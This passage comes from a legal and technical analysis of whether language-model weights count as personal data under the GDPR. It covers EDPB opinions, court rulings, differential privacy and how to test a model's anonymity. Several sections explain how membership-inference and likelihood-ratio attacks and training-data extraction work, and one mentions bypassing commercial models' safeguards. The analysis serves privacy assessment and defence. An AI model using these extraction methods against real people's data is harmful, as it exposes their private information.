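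The EDPB's focus on how likely someone is to extract the information is open to question, because the test in Recital 26 is how likely someone is to identify a person. A model that completes "Mia Müller lives at" with her address has already identified her. A locked cabinet of named patient files holds personal data however good the lock is. If weights are like the cabinet, a low likelihood of extraction shows only that the data is secure.

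Model weights are probably better compared to encrypted data. In its 2026 guidelines, the EDPB counts decryption among the means of identification, so data that a holder cannot realistically decrypt can be anonymous for that holder. Similarly, nobody can tell which people a model's weights are about, if any, until someone extracts information from them.

German regulators other than Hamburg had already been moving in this direction. The Baden-Württemberg authority said in October 2024 that people may be identifiable from data coded as numbers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal authority, the BfDI, took the opinion as its starting point in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025). In guidance published in July 2025, France's authority,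 the CNIL, also expects developers to examine their own models, reasoning that the GDPR will often apply because models memorise.

### Whether most large language models fail

Nolte and colleagues take the opinion to imply that most models trained on personal data must count as personal data, and they call its conditions for anonymity a very high bar. The opinion itself says only that such models will probably need a thorough evaluation, without predicting the result.

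They argue that language models memorise some of their training data, and that a model whose training data includes personal data therefore memorises personal data. The second claim does not follow from the first. A model might memorise 1 per cent of its training text, and that 1 per cent might consist of software licences and Bible verses. Researchers have extracted real names and telephone numbers from large models trained on the web, which shows that those models did memorise personal data. Someone would still have to show the same for a small model trained once on a carefully filtered collection.

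In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a response to the federal authority's consultation, Pesch (2025) argues more directly for a similar conclusion. She writes that researchers have extracted training data, some of it personal, from all relevant pre-trained language models. She concludes that at least some people are likely to be identified and that the models are therefore personal data. She accepts that a model could still be anonymous if extraction were possible but not reasonably likely, but she rules this out for public general-purpose models because researchers continue to attack them successfully.

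HmbBfDI drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, reasoning that if only researchers go to the trouble, the effort must be disproportionate for everyone else. The CJEU's ruling on the Greek scientist helps a little here, since it depended on the effort required and not on one journalist's success. Extraction research takes a lot of effort the first time, but published methods make it easier for whoever comes next. A company can block a known method on its own service but not on copies of the weights that other people have downloaded, so Pesch's argument is strongest for open-weight models.

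#### Answering "Who is ...?"

An extraction attack may not be needed to show that a chatbot contains personal data. Pesch notes that users can access training data by asking "Who is ...?" A general-purpose chatbot that answers such questions from its training closely resembles the models the EDPB set aside at the start of its opinion, those designed to reply with personal data about specific people. The EDPB does not specify whether that category includes these chatbots. If it does, most of them contain personal data. A developer could answer that it built the model to predict text, and that the model's ability to answer questions about people is a by-product. That is hard to maintain if the developer also trains the model to answer factual questions and advertises how well it does so.

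Many of the people in question are famous, but the GDPR has no exception for well-known people or published facts. On a plain reading of Article 4(1), if GPT-J can complete a sentence with the US president's surname, the model contains personal data about him, even though his surname is public.

The EDPB's 2026 guidelines complicate this. Their No Inference criterion disregards anything that follows from "general knowledge", which would include the name of the president. Taken literally, the criterion would let a model full of celebrity biographies pass. The EDPB probably didn't intend that. Its examples concern generalisations, such as a bank that learns from old loans which kinds of borrower fail to repay, then uses this to make a prediction about a new customer. The prediction is personal data about the new customer, but it does not make the old loan records information about that customer.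 A stored fact about a named politician is not a generalisation, and the final version of the guidelines would be clearer if it said so.

### The same weights in different hands

*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes the relative approach to models. It says that whether a model is personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. Suppose two companies download the same open-weight model, and one uses it only to translate machine manuals while the other uses it to look into job applicants. On VISCHER's view, the weights could be anonymous for the first company and personal data for the second.

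*SRB* has since strengthened the idea that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another, but it gives less support to distinguishing holders by what they plan to ask. A holder's inability to obtain personal data is a firmer basis for the distinction than its lack of intent to do so. The translation company could ask about people at any time, and the EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motive. Its opinion also counts personal data that someone obtains by accident.

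Pesch argues that a company that only uses an existing model usually adds little to the risk for people in the original training data, so regulators should concentrate on the risks of the company's own processing. This approach would take the translation company's harmless use into account without calling the model anonymous. The company would still hold personal data, but it would have a good case that holding it is justified.

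For the clinic, the answer varies with where it keeps the weights and whom it lets near them.

| What the clinic does with the model | Who could get data out, and how | Likely status of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it for its own staff | Staff, who have the letters and can use them as prompts | Personal data for the clinic, unless thorough tests recover nothing |
| Lets other clinics query it for a fee | Customers, within any limits the clinic sets, and its own staff | The same for the clinic; customers never hold the weights |
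| Gives a copy to the university | Researchers with full access to the weights but no letters | Possibly anonymous for the university |
| Publishes it | Anyone, including patients' colleagues and neighbours, with unlimited attempts | Very hard to defend as anonymous |

The EDPB accepts that an authority may reach a different conclusion about an internal model than about a public one, and may expect less testing. This is of limited help to the clinic, because its staff know the patients' names and have the letters, so they are better placed than anyone to prompt the model effectively. Even if a doctor could read the same information in the file, extracting it from the model may not be harmless. She might be writing about a different patient with the same surname when the model inserts the teacher's epilepsy, and the opinion covers accidents of this kind.

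Selling access lets the clinic limit the number of queries, keep a log and shut the service down, although Brännvall and colleagues point out that recipients keep the answers they have already received. Anyone with a copy of the weights can examine them without limit.

The answer is least certain for the university. Its researchers don't have the letters, so they can't use prompts that need a long stretch of the original text, but they can use one that needs only the teacher's name. If the university is likely to pass the weights on to someone who may have better means, the rule from *SRB* makes the weights personal data for that transfer.

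The clinic also has to consider what was already in the model it fine-tuned. Somebody else built that open-weight model, and it may already have held data about politicians, journalists and forum users before it was trained on the clinic's letters. Pesch thinks this older data matters less when an organisation builds a specialised model, as long as fine-tuning doesn't make it easier to extract. The assessment should then concentrate on the new data. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but any older data would still be in the file if the clinic published it.

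### One extractable person

Suppose the clinic tests its model and finds that nobody can recover anything about 1,999 of its 2,000 patients, but that the model gives the teacher's diagnosis when prompted with her name. Under the EDPB's rule on mixed datasets, one such person is enough to make the holder treat the whole dataset as containing personal data, unless it handles the parts separately. The clinic can't remove the teacher's data from the weights as it could delete her row from a table, so the law covers the entire model.

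The larger the training set, the harder this is to avoid. If each of n people has the same small chance p of being extractable, independently of the others, the chance that none of them is extractable is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

For the clinic to be 95 per cent sure that none of its 2,000 patients' data can be extracted, p must be below about 1 in 39,000. For a company that trains a model on web pages about 100 million people, p must be below about 1 in 2 billion. In practice the chance differs from person to person, because repetition makes some people's data much easier to extract, and this variation makes it more likely that at least one person's data can be extracted.

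The word "insignificant" is ambiguous because the likelihood of extraction can be averaged across people or assessed for each person. If users could extract details about 100 of those 100 million people, someone picked at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of being among the 100, which sounds insignificant. For the 100 themselves, extraction may be close to certain. The opinion requires the likelihood to be insignificant "for any data subject", and the 2026 guidelines say a technique can succeed even if it works against only one individual. Both suggest that the likelihood should not be averaged across people, so a developer can't rely on the one-in-a-million figure.

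Under this rule, developers still have a reason to reduce the number of extractable people from 1,000 to one, even though the model falls under the GDPR either way. Many of the GDPR's duties depend on the level of risk, so a developer with one extractable person will find it easier to justify keeping the model and to secure it adequately. The other 1,999 patients also don't acquire rights over information that isn't in the model. Developers may still object that the rule makes anonymity unattainable for any large model, but it is difficult to defend the alternative, which is to tell the teacher that her diagnosis is unprotected because the model reveals nobody else's.

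The rule is harder to defend for sensitive data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU held that if a company collects a mixed dataset in bulk and can't separate the items at collection, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing sensitive data unless an exemption applies. The EDPB cites that ruling as a parallel to its own rule on mixed datasets. If the ruling applied to weights, a developer would need an exemption such as explicit consent just to store a general-purpose model with one extractable diagnosis. The 2024 opinion mentions the ruling but leaves sensitive data out of its analysis. The clinic's model is full of health data, so the clinic would need an exemption whether or not the ruling applied to weights.

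### A voice, an address and a false accusation

A model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice is the clearest case of a model that is itself personal data, and the EDPB uses it as an example. The model relates to that person because the developer trained it on their recordings to reproduce their voice. Deleting their name from the file changes little, because friends and colleagues can still recognise the voice. A model trained on 10,000 speakers to produce new voices relates to a particular speaker only if someone can recover that speaker's voice from it.

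If a published language model recites a private individual's home address when a user types her name, its weights are personal data for everyone who has them, even if the model contains no information about any other private person. The address is information about her, her name identifies her, and anyone with the model can get the address by typing her name. This is true even if the address came from a public web page, since Nolte and colleagues note that personal data keeps its legal status when somebody publishes it. The answer changes if the model gives the address only after a user enters most of a document that contains it, because people who have the document can only confirm what they already know, and people who don't have it may get nothing.

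False statements are harder to classify. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, which would make no sense if inaccurate data were not personal data, and the EDPB says that people may extract inaccurate data from a model. So when a chatbot's answer falsely described the German court reporter as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered, that answer was personal data about him. Whether the weights also contained the false statement depends on where it came from. If a model trained without the articles that named him did not produce the statement, it came from data about him, and the weights relate to him.

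A model can also produce false statements about people who do not appear in its training data, as Pesch points out. For example, when a user asks for a biography, it can invent a criminal record. The answer is still personal data if it names a real person, but the weights hold nothing about them. Repeating the prompt doesn't show whether a false statement was memorized or invented, because the same prompt produces the same probabilities each time and either kind can recur consistently. The opinion's test for anonymity protects people whose data was used in training, so it doesn't cover invented statements about people absent from that data.

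This leaves an odd gap, since a false accusation harms its victim equally in both cases. Pesch thinks the debate has focused too much on extraction and too little on falsehoods. HmbBfDI offers more here than its critics sometimes acknowledge. It says people can demand access, correction and, where applicable, erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs. That remedy doesn't depend on what the weights contain.

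### Filters over unchanged weights

Suppose the clinic finds that its model reveals the teacher's diagnosis and adds a filter that blocks any answer containing her name. The filter doesn't change the weights. The EDPB considers such measures relevant to how likely users are to obtain personal data through queries, but says they may not reduce the risk from anyone with direct access to the model. An assessment has to consider the risks from both queries and direct access.

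A working filter can therefore change the position of a customer who only sends queries, but not that of the clinic, which has the weights and can switch the filter off. If the clinic publishes the weights, the filter offers almost no protection, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it. The CNIL allows for this difference by accepting that robust filters may take the use of a whole system outside the GDPR even though the model inside it contains personal data.

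Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues bypassed the safeguards on two commercial models, which raises the question of how robust a filter has to be. A filter that looks for the teacher's name will also miss an answer about "the 34-year-old teacher". Still, filters may be the best remedy available for some people. Pesch, who is critical of the developers' position, thinks they could sometimes be an adequate response to an erasure request, partly because removing one person's data from a model may make other people's data easier to extract.

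### California, Japan and the United Kingdom

California's Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy act to say that personal information can exist in various formats. These include "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files, encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Under the amended act, numbers can be personal information even if nobody can read them.

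The wording is broader than the EDPB's test because it depends on what a system is capable of outputting, with no express requirement that anyone be reasonably likely to obtain that output. It is narrower because it describes a format in which personal information can exist, without declaring every such system to be personal information. The act also excludes much publicly available information, so being able to output the president's name would not bring a model within it. It is unclear whether "system" means a filtered chatbot or its bare weights, which may be able to produce outputs that the chatbot cannot.

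Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission takes a position closer to Denmark's. In its published answers to questions on the country's privacy law, it says that trained parameters are not personal information as long as they do not correspond to a specific individual. This treats weights as coefficients for a calculation, but evidence about a particular model could show that the condition is not met. If a model reliably links a woman's name to her address, its parameters arguably correspond to a specific individual.

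In the United Kingdom, whose data protection law still largely follows the GDPR, the Information Commissioner's Office has said since 2020 that models can contain personal data. The office repeated this in December 2024 in response to developers who said their generative models store no personal data. It added that it needed to do more analysis of when people could retrieve such data, and it singled out openly available models as a concern.

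### What the courts have said

No court appears to have decided, as a necessary part of its judgment, whether a model's weights are personal data. Two German courts have come close, both in cases about Meta's plan to train on its users' public posts.

In May 2025, after a summary examination in urgent proceedings, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on users' posts. The dispute was about whether Meta could use the posts, which everyone agreed were personal data. In weighing up the harm to users, the judges made two remarks that opposite sides of the debate can quote. They said that an AI system is not the same as a data archive and normally consists only of parameters for calculating probabilities, but they also recognised a legally relevant risk that the model would "remember" personal data and reproduce it.

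The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) went further that August. Meta had conceded that its model might output personal data about private individuals but insisted that the probability was extremely low. The judges reasoned that if a model can output such data even though its developer has programmed it not to, the data must be in the model. They also observed that people cannot find out whether a model contains their data, whereas they can with a search engine.

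This is the clearest judicial statement so far, but it did not determine the outcome. The court rejected the application because the Dutch foundation that brought it had waited too long to seek an urgent order. The judges also failed to ask whether an extremely unlikely output might count as insignificant. Moos (2025), a German lawyer, summarises the ruling in the same way and calls the question still entirely open.

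Cases in Ireland and Italy have not settled whether a trained model is itself personal data. The Irish data protection authority took the social network X to the High Court in August 2024 over the training of its chatbot Grok, but the case ended when the company gave an undertaking, and the court did not rule on what the model contained. The Italian authority's dispute with OpenAI has mainly concerned how the company trained ChatGPT and what it told people about the training.

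A data protection court could borrow its method of proof from the Munich judgment on song lyrics. According to the editors' headnotes in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the published text of that judgment, judges can establish that a model contains a memorised work by comparing the original with the model's response to a simple prompt, without anyone having to locate a distinct record inside the model. The teacher could prove in the same way that a model contains her diagnosis. If the defendant were the university, she would also have to show that somebody there could realistically have written the prompt.

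## How a claim that a model is anonymous can be tested

The teacher can show that the model contains her diagnosis with a single prompt that makes the model output it. The clinic can call the model anonymous only if it shows that nobody is reasonably likely to find such a prompt for any of its 2,000 patients. It can't try every prompt, but it can compare the model with one trained without a given patient's letters, or limit how much any letter can change the weights during training. It can also attack the model itself and count how often the attacks succeed.

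### With and without one patient's letters

A model fails the EDPB's No Inference criterion if someone can prompt it into revealing something specific and meaningful about a person. A guess that Connor likes green doesn't count if it rests only on green being a popular colour. The two kinds of inference are harder to tell apart in a model's output. If the clinic's model writes "epilepsy" after the teacher's name, it may have learned this from her letters, or it may write "epilepsy" after any name because so many of the letters are about epilepsy.

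Ideally, the EDPB would have the holder trace how the inference came about, but this is rarely possible with billions of weights. The holder can instead compare the results of using two versions of the data, much as researchers do to measure counterfactual memorisation. D is the original data, D′ is the same data without one person's records, and A is the process applied to each. For the clinic, A(D) is the model fine-tuned on all its letters, and A(D′) is the model it would have got without any of the teacher's letters. If both models are equally likely to write "epilepsy" after her name, the inference is like the one about Connor. If A(D) is much more likely to do so, it holds information about her.

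It is hard to make this comparison for every patient. Training involves chance, so two models trained on the same letters will differ a little. To recognise a difference caused by one patient's letters, the clinic would need several models trained with them and several trained without them. Training five models without each patient's letters would take 10,000 runs. If the clinic has already deleted the letters, it can't make the comparison. It may then argue that the inference could have come from general knowledge, but this creates only a presumption that others can rebut.

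Leaving out many patients at once would save effort, but it adds another source of error. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They replaced about 0.2 per cent of the training chunks with documents of their own and used the institute's released model as the version without them. The new model also became better at predicting scientific papers that were in neither model's training data, because it had been trained on similar ones. This improvement was nearly twice as large as the additional gain for papers that were in its training data. Banaei and colleagues could separate the two effects because they had paired similar documents and randomly chosen which of each pair to include.

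#### A model trained on real patient notes

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) used matched patients in a similar way. They trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B for three passes over 378,000 notes about 27,000 American patients. For each of six sensitive diagnoses, they picked 200 patients from the training data and 200 similar patients from outside it, about half of whom had the diagnosis. They gave the model some facts about a patient, had it write a clinical note and used another language model to check whether the note disclosed the diagnosis.

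The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method ranks a random person with the diagnosis above a random person without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the attacker knows | AUC, patients in the training data | Difference from patients outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same and the name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
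| The same and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor, practice location | 0.74 | 0.22 |

In the first three rows, the attacker learns little, and almost all of it comes from patterns in the population. In the last row, much of what the attacker learns comes from the patient's own notes, and the attacker needs only the information on an appointment reminder. For HIV, the difference was 0.32.

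In the last setting, 98 per cent of the model's disclosures of an abortion were correct. But about half the test patients had had an abortion, compared with less than 8 per cent of the patients in the training data. If the model's rates of true and false disclosure stayed the same in that wider group, about 80 per cent of its disclosures would be correct, which is still accurate enough to do harm.

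Ronaghi and colleagues left names in the notes and chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, so a clinic that removes names first might see less leakage. Counting copied words would have overstated the harm, because 36 per cent of the text the model copied in the last setting was template wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the difference between A(D) and A(D′) in advance, for every person and every possible inference. A training process has this property if, for any two datasets that differ only in one person's data and any set of outcomes O:

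Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε gives more protection. δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Leaving δ aside, the definition also limits how much anyone can learn from the model about whether a person was in the data:

odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the teacher's letters were in the training data, or odds of 1 to 99. With ε = 1, the model can multiply those odds by at most 2.72, which gives 2.72 to 99, or 2.7 per cent. With ε = 8, it can multiply them by up to 2,981, which gives about 30 to 1, or 97 per cent.

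| ε | Highest possible belief, starting from 1% | Highest possible belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88.1% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and a model trained with ε = 8 may reveal far less in practice. But the guarantee alone would not rule out an outsider becoming nearly certain.

The EDPB asks something very similar in a footnote, namely whether the data lead to a "significantly different" belief about the person. It does not say how large a change is significant, and its draft does not mention differential privacy. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a value for ε. They report that NIST, the US standards institute, says values below 1 are generally considered reasonable. NIST also notes that many deployments have used values between 1 and 20, and that the upper end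 of this range does not always give meaningful protection.

In the usual method, the training program calculates how each letter would change the weights on its own. It shrinks any change larger than a fixed limit down to that limit, adds the changes together and adds random noise before it updates the weights. Since no letter can contribute a change larger than the limit, the noise makes it hard to tell whether a particular letter was in the training data. The program repeats this at every step and keeps a running total of ε.

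#### Whose data the guarantee covers

The guarantee protects whatever the developer treats as one unit. If the clinic protects each letter with ε = 1 and has eight letters about the teacher, the limits add up to a weaker guarantee of ε = 8 for her. The clinic can instead treat all her letters as one unit, but it then has to limit their combined effect on the weights. Even then, her guarantee wouldn't cover a letter about her brother that mentions her epilepsy.

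Google's VaultGemma is a language model with a billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They treat repeated sequences as separate units, and some documents entered the training data up to seven times. If someone's address appears in four sequences, the guarantee for that person therefore weakens to ε = 8.

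The clinic could instead apply differential privacy only when it fine-tunes an existing model. Sinha and colleagues warn that this leaves the original training data unprotected, so the model could still reveal whatever it had memorised before the clinic obtained it.

#### The cost in accuracy

VaultGemma scored 11 per cent on a trivia test, while Google's ordinary model of the same size, Gemma 3 1B, scored 40 per cent. On easy science questions, they scored 52 and 71 per cent. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy protection doesn't account for the whole difference. Sinha and colleagues say VaultGemma is roughly as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. But they detected no memorisation when they prompted it with 50-token extracts from about a million training samples, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some of its training data.

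In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025), models assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries and were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and wrong codes. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.52. The best of three private methods scored 0.33 at ε = 6, 0.29 at ε = 4 and 0.26 at ε = 2, so even the weakest privacy guarantee, ε = 6, lowered the score by more than a third.

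Dufour and Duncan also tried to identify which summaries were in the training data. Their attack did no better than chance against the private models at any value of ε, and they suggest that the presence of noise matters more than the exact value of ε. The evidence for this is thin, because the same attack reached an AUC of only 0.57 against the unprotected model and so could hardly have detected differences between the private ones.

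### Membership inference

Attacks of this kind are called membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested them on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, using hospital discharge records among other data. An attacker usually needs a patient's letter to run one against the clinic's model, and someone who has the teacher's letter already knows her diagnosis. The method is more useful to the clinic as a test. If nobody could tell whether her letters were in the training data, even with the best possible attack, then nobody could use the model to learn much that depends on those letters.

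The likelihood ratio attack, one of the strongest, works as follows:

1. The tester trains many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of letters, so that about half the models have seen any given letter.
2. For each letter, the tester records how well each reference model predicts it. This gives one set of scores from models that saw the letter and another from models that didn't.
3. The tester scores the letter on the model under test.
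4. The tester calculates how likely that score would be for a model that saw the letter, and divides this by how likely it would be for one that didn't.
5. If the ratio is above a threshold, the tester flags the letter as training data.

Suppose the teacher's letter has an average loss of 1.6 in models that trained on it and 2.0 in models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If its loss in the clinic's model is 1.6, the likelihood ratio is e², or about 7.4. That would raise a 1 per cent belief that the model trained on the letter to about 7 per cent, the most that a guarantee of ε = 2 allows, because differential privacy limits the same ratio that this attack estimates.

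#### Why averages mislead

An attack that recognised 1 per cent of the training letters with certainty and guessed about the rest would have an AUC of 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing alone. But if the clinic had one letter for each of its 2,000 patients, 20 of them would be fully exposed. Researchers therefore prefer to set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags only, say, 1 per cent of records outside the training data (the false positive rate), and then report the proportion of training records it finds (the true positive rate). Even this can hide the people most at risk. Brännvall and colleagues cite an attack that found 4 per cent of records at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, but found the most exposed record 99.9 per cent of the time.

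Even a low false positive rate matters because training records are usually a small minority of the candidates. If 2,000 of 500,000 candidate records were in the training data, a false positive rate of 1 per cent would wrongly flag 4,980 records, more than twice the number of real training records. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that these rates are averages and guarantee nothing about any individual inference.

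#### Results on language models

Membership inference works poorly on text that a large model was trained on only once. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to attack models with up to a billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained once on a typical amount of data. For one model trained on its data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.57 after the first pass to 0.80 after the last.

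Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that the attack most confidently placed in the training data. Of these, 713 were in the training data. But an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of extracting even the easiest of them. An attack can therefore correctly identify a text as training data even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it.

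Banaei and colleagues had an ideal comparison, a twin model whose training differed only in the documents they had swapped. Even so, a standard attack with a single threshold for all kinds of text found only 3.8 per cent of the documents the model had seen once, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The attack found most of the scientific papers once the training data contained somewhere between four and eight copies of each.

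Fine-tuned models like the clinic's are much more exposed. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare the fine-tuned model with the original model, which anyone can download if it is open-weight. They look only at the places where the fine-tuned model's first guess for the next token is wrong. Fine-tuning will usually have made the correct token more likely in those places if the text was in the training data. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, this attack found 66.3 per cent of the Wikipedia passages used to fine-tune GPT-2, while the best earlier attack found 17.5 per cent.

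The way a developer fine-tunes a model greatly affects how many of the training texts can be found. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. A method called LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The table shows the share of training texts that Ilić and colleagues found in a collection of news articles, again at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

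| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA would be a sensible choice for the clinic, but the last row shows that it doesn't make a model anonymous.

### Proving that a model was trained on your data

Suppose the teacher suspects a company trained its model on her letter. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference can't prove it. She would have to show that a model not trained on the letter would be very unlikely to behave as this one does. To measure how unlikely, she would need to train such models herself, and she has neither the company's training data nor the money.

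Researchers have tried several substitutes. One is to test the model on documents written after its training ended, which can't have been in its training data. But newer documents differ in topic and wording, and Brännvall and colleagues cite a study of eight such collections in which a method that didn't use the model did better than the attacks. Another substitute is to compare the model's behaviour on a published text and its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication affects what others write, so a model may have been trained on quotations from a text even if it wasn't trained on the text itself. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag records that only resemble training records, which a company could point out in court.

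Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof. One is to extract a long passage from the model, and another is to put a statistical watermark in the text before publishing it. A third uses random strings. Suppose each letter contains a random nine-digit number that appears nowhere else. There are a billion such numbers, and the teacher could rank them by how likely the model finds each one in her letter. If hers is among the top 1,000, the chance of this happening without training on the letter is at most:

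1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = one in a million

Banaei and colleagues partly answer the main argument. When a developer publishes its data and training recipe, an outsider can train a reference model. A reference model that differed from the twin only in the order of its training data gave 92 per cent of the twin's advantage over guessing. A tester can also combine evidence from many documents. With the twin, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. This could help a newspaper with a large archive, but not a patient who has only one letter to test against a closed model.

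*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) proposes another approach, which limits the share of flagged records that are false positives. The method still needs examples of records that were not in the training data, which an outsider can't reliably get.

The clinic doesn't have this problem when it tests its own model. It knows which letters it used, and before training it can set aside a random group of patients for comparison. A test that is poor evidence when an outsider runs it can therefore be good evidence when the developer does. This is a good reason to place the burden of proof on developers, as the EDPB did in its 2024 opinion.

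### What a failed attack shows

Suppose the clinic runs 1,000 random trials of an attack and none succeeds. If the true success rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^1,000. That chance is about 5 per cent when q is 0.3 per cent, so the clinic can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. For any large number of trials with no successes, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

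The law sets a much higher standard, because the likelihood has to be insignificant for every person. For the clinic to be 95 per cent sure that none of its 2,000 patients' data can be extracted, the chance for each patient must be below about 1 in 39,000. It would take about 117,000 random trials without a successful extraction to support that figure. The clinic could instead test all 2,000 patients, but many possible prompts would remain untried.

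Real tests also produce false alarms. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000 and is applied to 1,000 training records. Even if nothing leaks, one flag is likely by chance, and the tester needs at least four flags before the result clearly differs from chance. The amount of leakage such a test can reliably detect depends on how good the attack is.

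| Share of leaking records that the attack finds | Smallest leak the test reliably detects |
|---|---|
| All | 0.67%, about 7 records in 1,000 |
| Half | 1.35%, about 14 records |
| One in ten | 6.8%, about 68 records |

A report that says "no leakage detected" without giving this limit may therefore not rule out dozens of exposed patients. It also covers only the attack the tester tried.

### Validating the test

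Brännvall and colleagues propose validating a re-identification test like any other measuring instrument. Before a laboratory may screen meat for drug residues, it must show that its method misses at most 5 per cent of the samples that exceed the limit. A developer would likewise try its attack on cases where it knows the answer, then report the smallest leak the attack can detect, whether the attack tends to over- or underestimate leakage, and how uncertain the result is.

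The clinic could do this by inserting letters about invented patients into its training data. If the attack can't find the invented patients, its failure to find real ones means little. If it finds half of them, the clinic has a rough idea of which row of the table applies. The clinic would still be assuming that real patients are no easier to find than invented ones.

A test's set-up can change its result several-fold. In an earlier experiment by Brännvall and colleagues, an attack found 12.9 per cent of the training images with 64 reference models but, in one version, only 2.7 per cent with eight. A developer could save money by using fewer reference models and also get a more reassuring result. Brännvall and colleagues therefore recommend that the tester choose the attacks and thresholds in advance, report results for the most exposed records, and be independent of whoever decides on the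 release. The test also has to take place before anyone deletes the training data. The researchers have not yet tried the whole proposed procedure on a model, and they concede that results from one model and dataset may not apply to another.

Regulators have so far given little guidance on this. The EDPB's draft tells controllers to document their testing but not how to design a test or judge its quality. There seems to be demand for more. Brännvall and colleagues, whose paper grew out of their own reply to the consultation on the draft, counted at least 13 replies out of 62 to an earlier EDPB consultation, on pseudonymisation, that asked for a method of assessing risk. They also describe some tools already in use:

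- Findata, the Finnish authority for the reuse of health data, has researchers complete a form of 28 questions before a model may leave its secure environment. One question is whether they have tested the model against attacks.
- SACRO-ML, a software package for such environments, warns about risky settings before training and attacks the model afterwards.
- NIST tells US agencies to document that they validated their tests, without explaining how to do it.

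In a 2022 pilot, Sweden's data protection authority examined a model that two healthcare providers wanted to train jointly without exchanging patient records. Each provider would have the model and could attack it, so the authority could not rule out that each would gain access to the other's personal data. It reached this conclusion without needing a successful attack.

### Weights and query services

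The EDPB's draft does not specify whether testers should examine a model's weights or its outputs. The best-established membership attacks use only outputs, so testers can use much the same attacks in either case. But anyone who has the weights can also study them directly. Brännvall and colleagues note that researchers have in some cases reconstructed a significant part of a classifier's training data from its weights, a risk that a membership test would not reveal.

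If the clinic only lets users query the model, its test can apply the same limits it places on them, such as a maximum number of questions. The test should allow a wide margin above those limits, because attackers can spread their queries across many accounts. Anthropic has reported campaigns to copy its models that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Returning only a label, such as a diagnosis code, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because some attacks need only the label.

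If a better attack appears, the clinic can shut down a query service but can't recall published weights, so a test of weights has to allow for attacks that don't exist yet. Ilić and colleagues show how quickly such a test can become outdated. On the same fine-tuned model, a better attack raised the share of training texts that an attacker could find from 17.5 to 66.3 per cent.

The clinic could test with a more capable attacker than it expects, such as one who has most of the letters, but this would not account for new methods of attack. Differential privacy covers methods that nobody has invented yet, but for medical coding it gave much worse results even at an ε of 6. An ε of 6 could still let an outsider's belief rise from 1 to 80 per cent.

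## What duties follow: erasure, access, correction and orders to delete models

Suppose the teacher learns that the clinic used her letters in its search system and drafting model, and she asks it to erase everything it holds about her. Article 17 of the GDPR gives her a right to erasure on several grounds. The ones most likely to help her are that the clinic no longer needs the data, she has withdrawn the consent it relied on, she has successfully objected to the processing, or the processing was unlawful. The clinic has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex.

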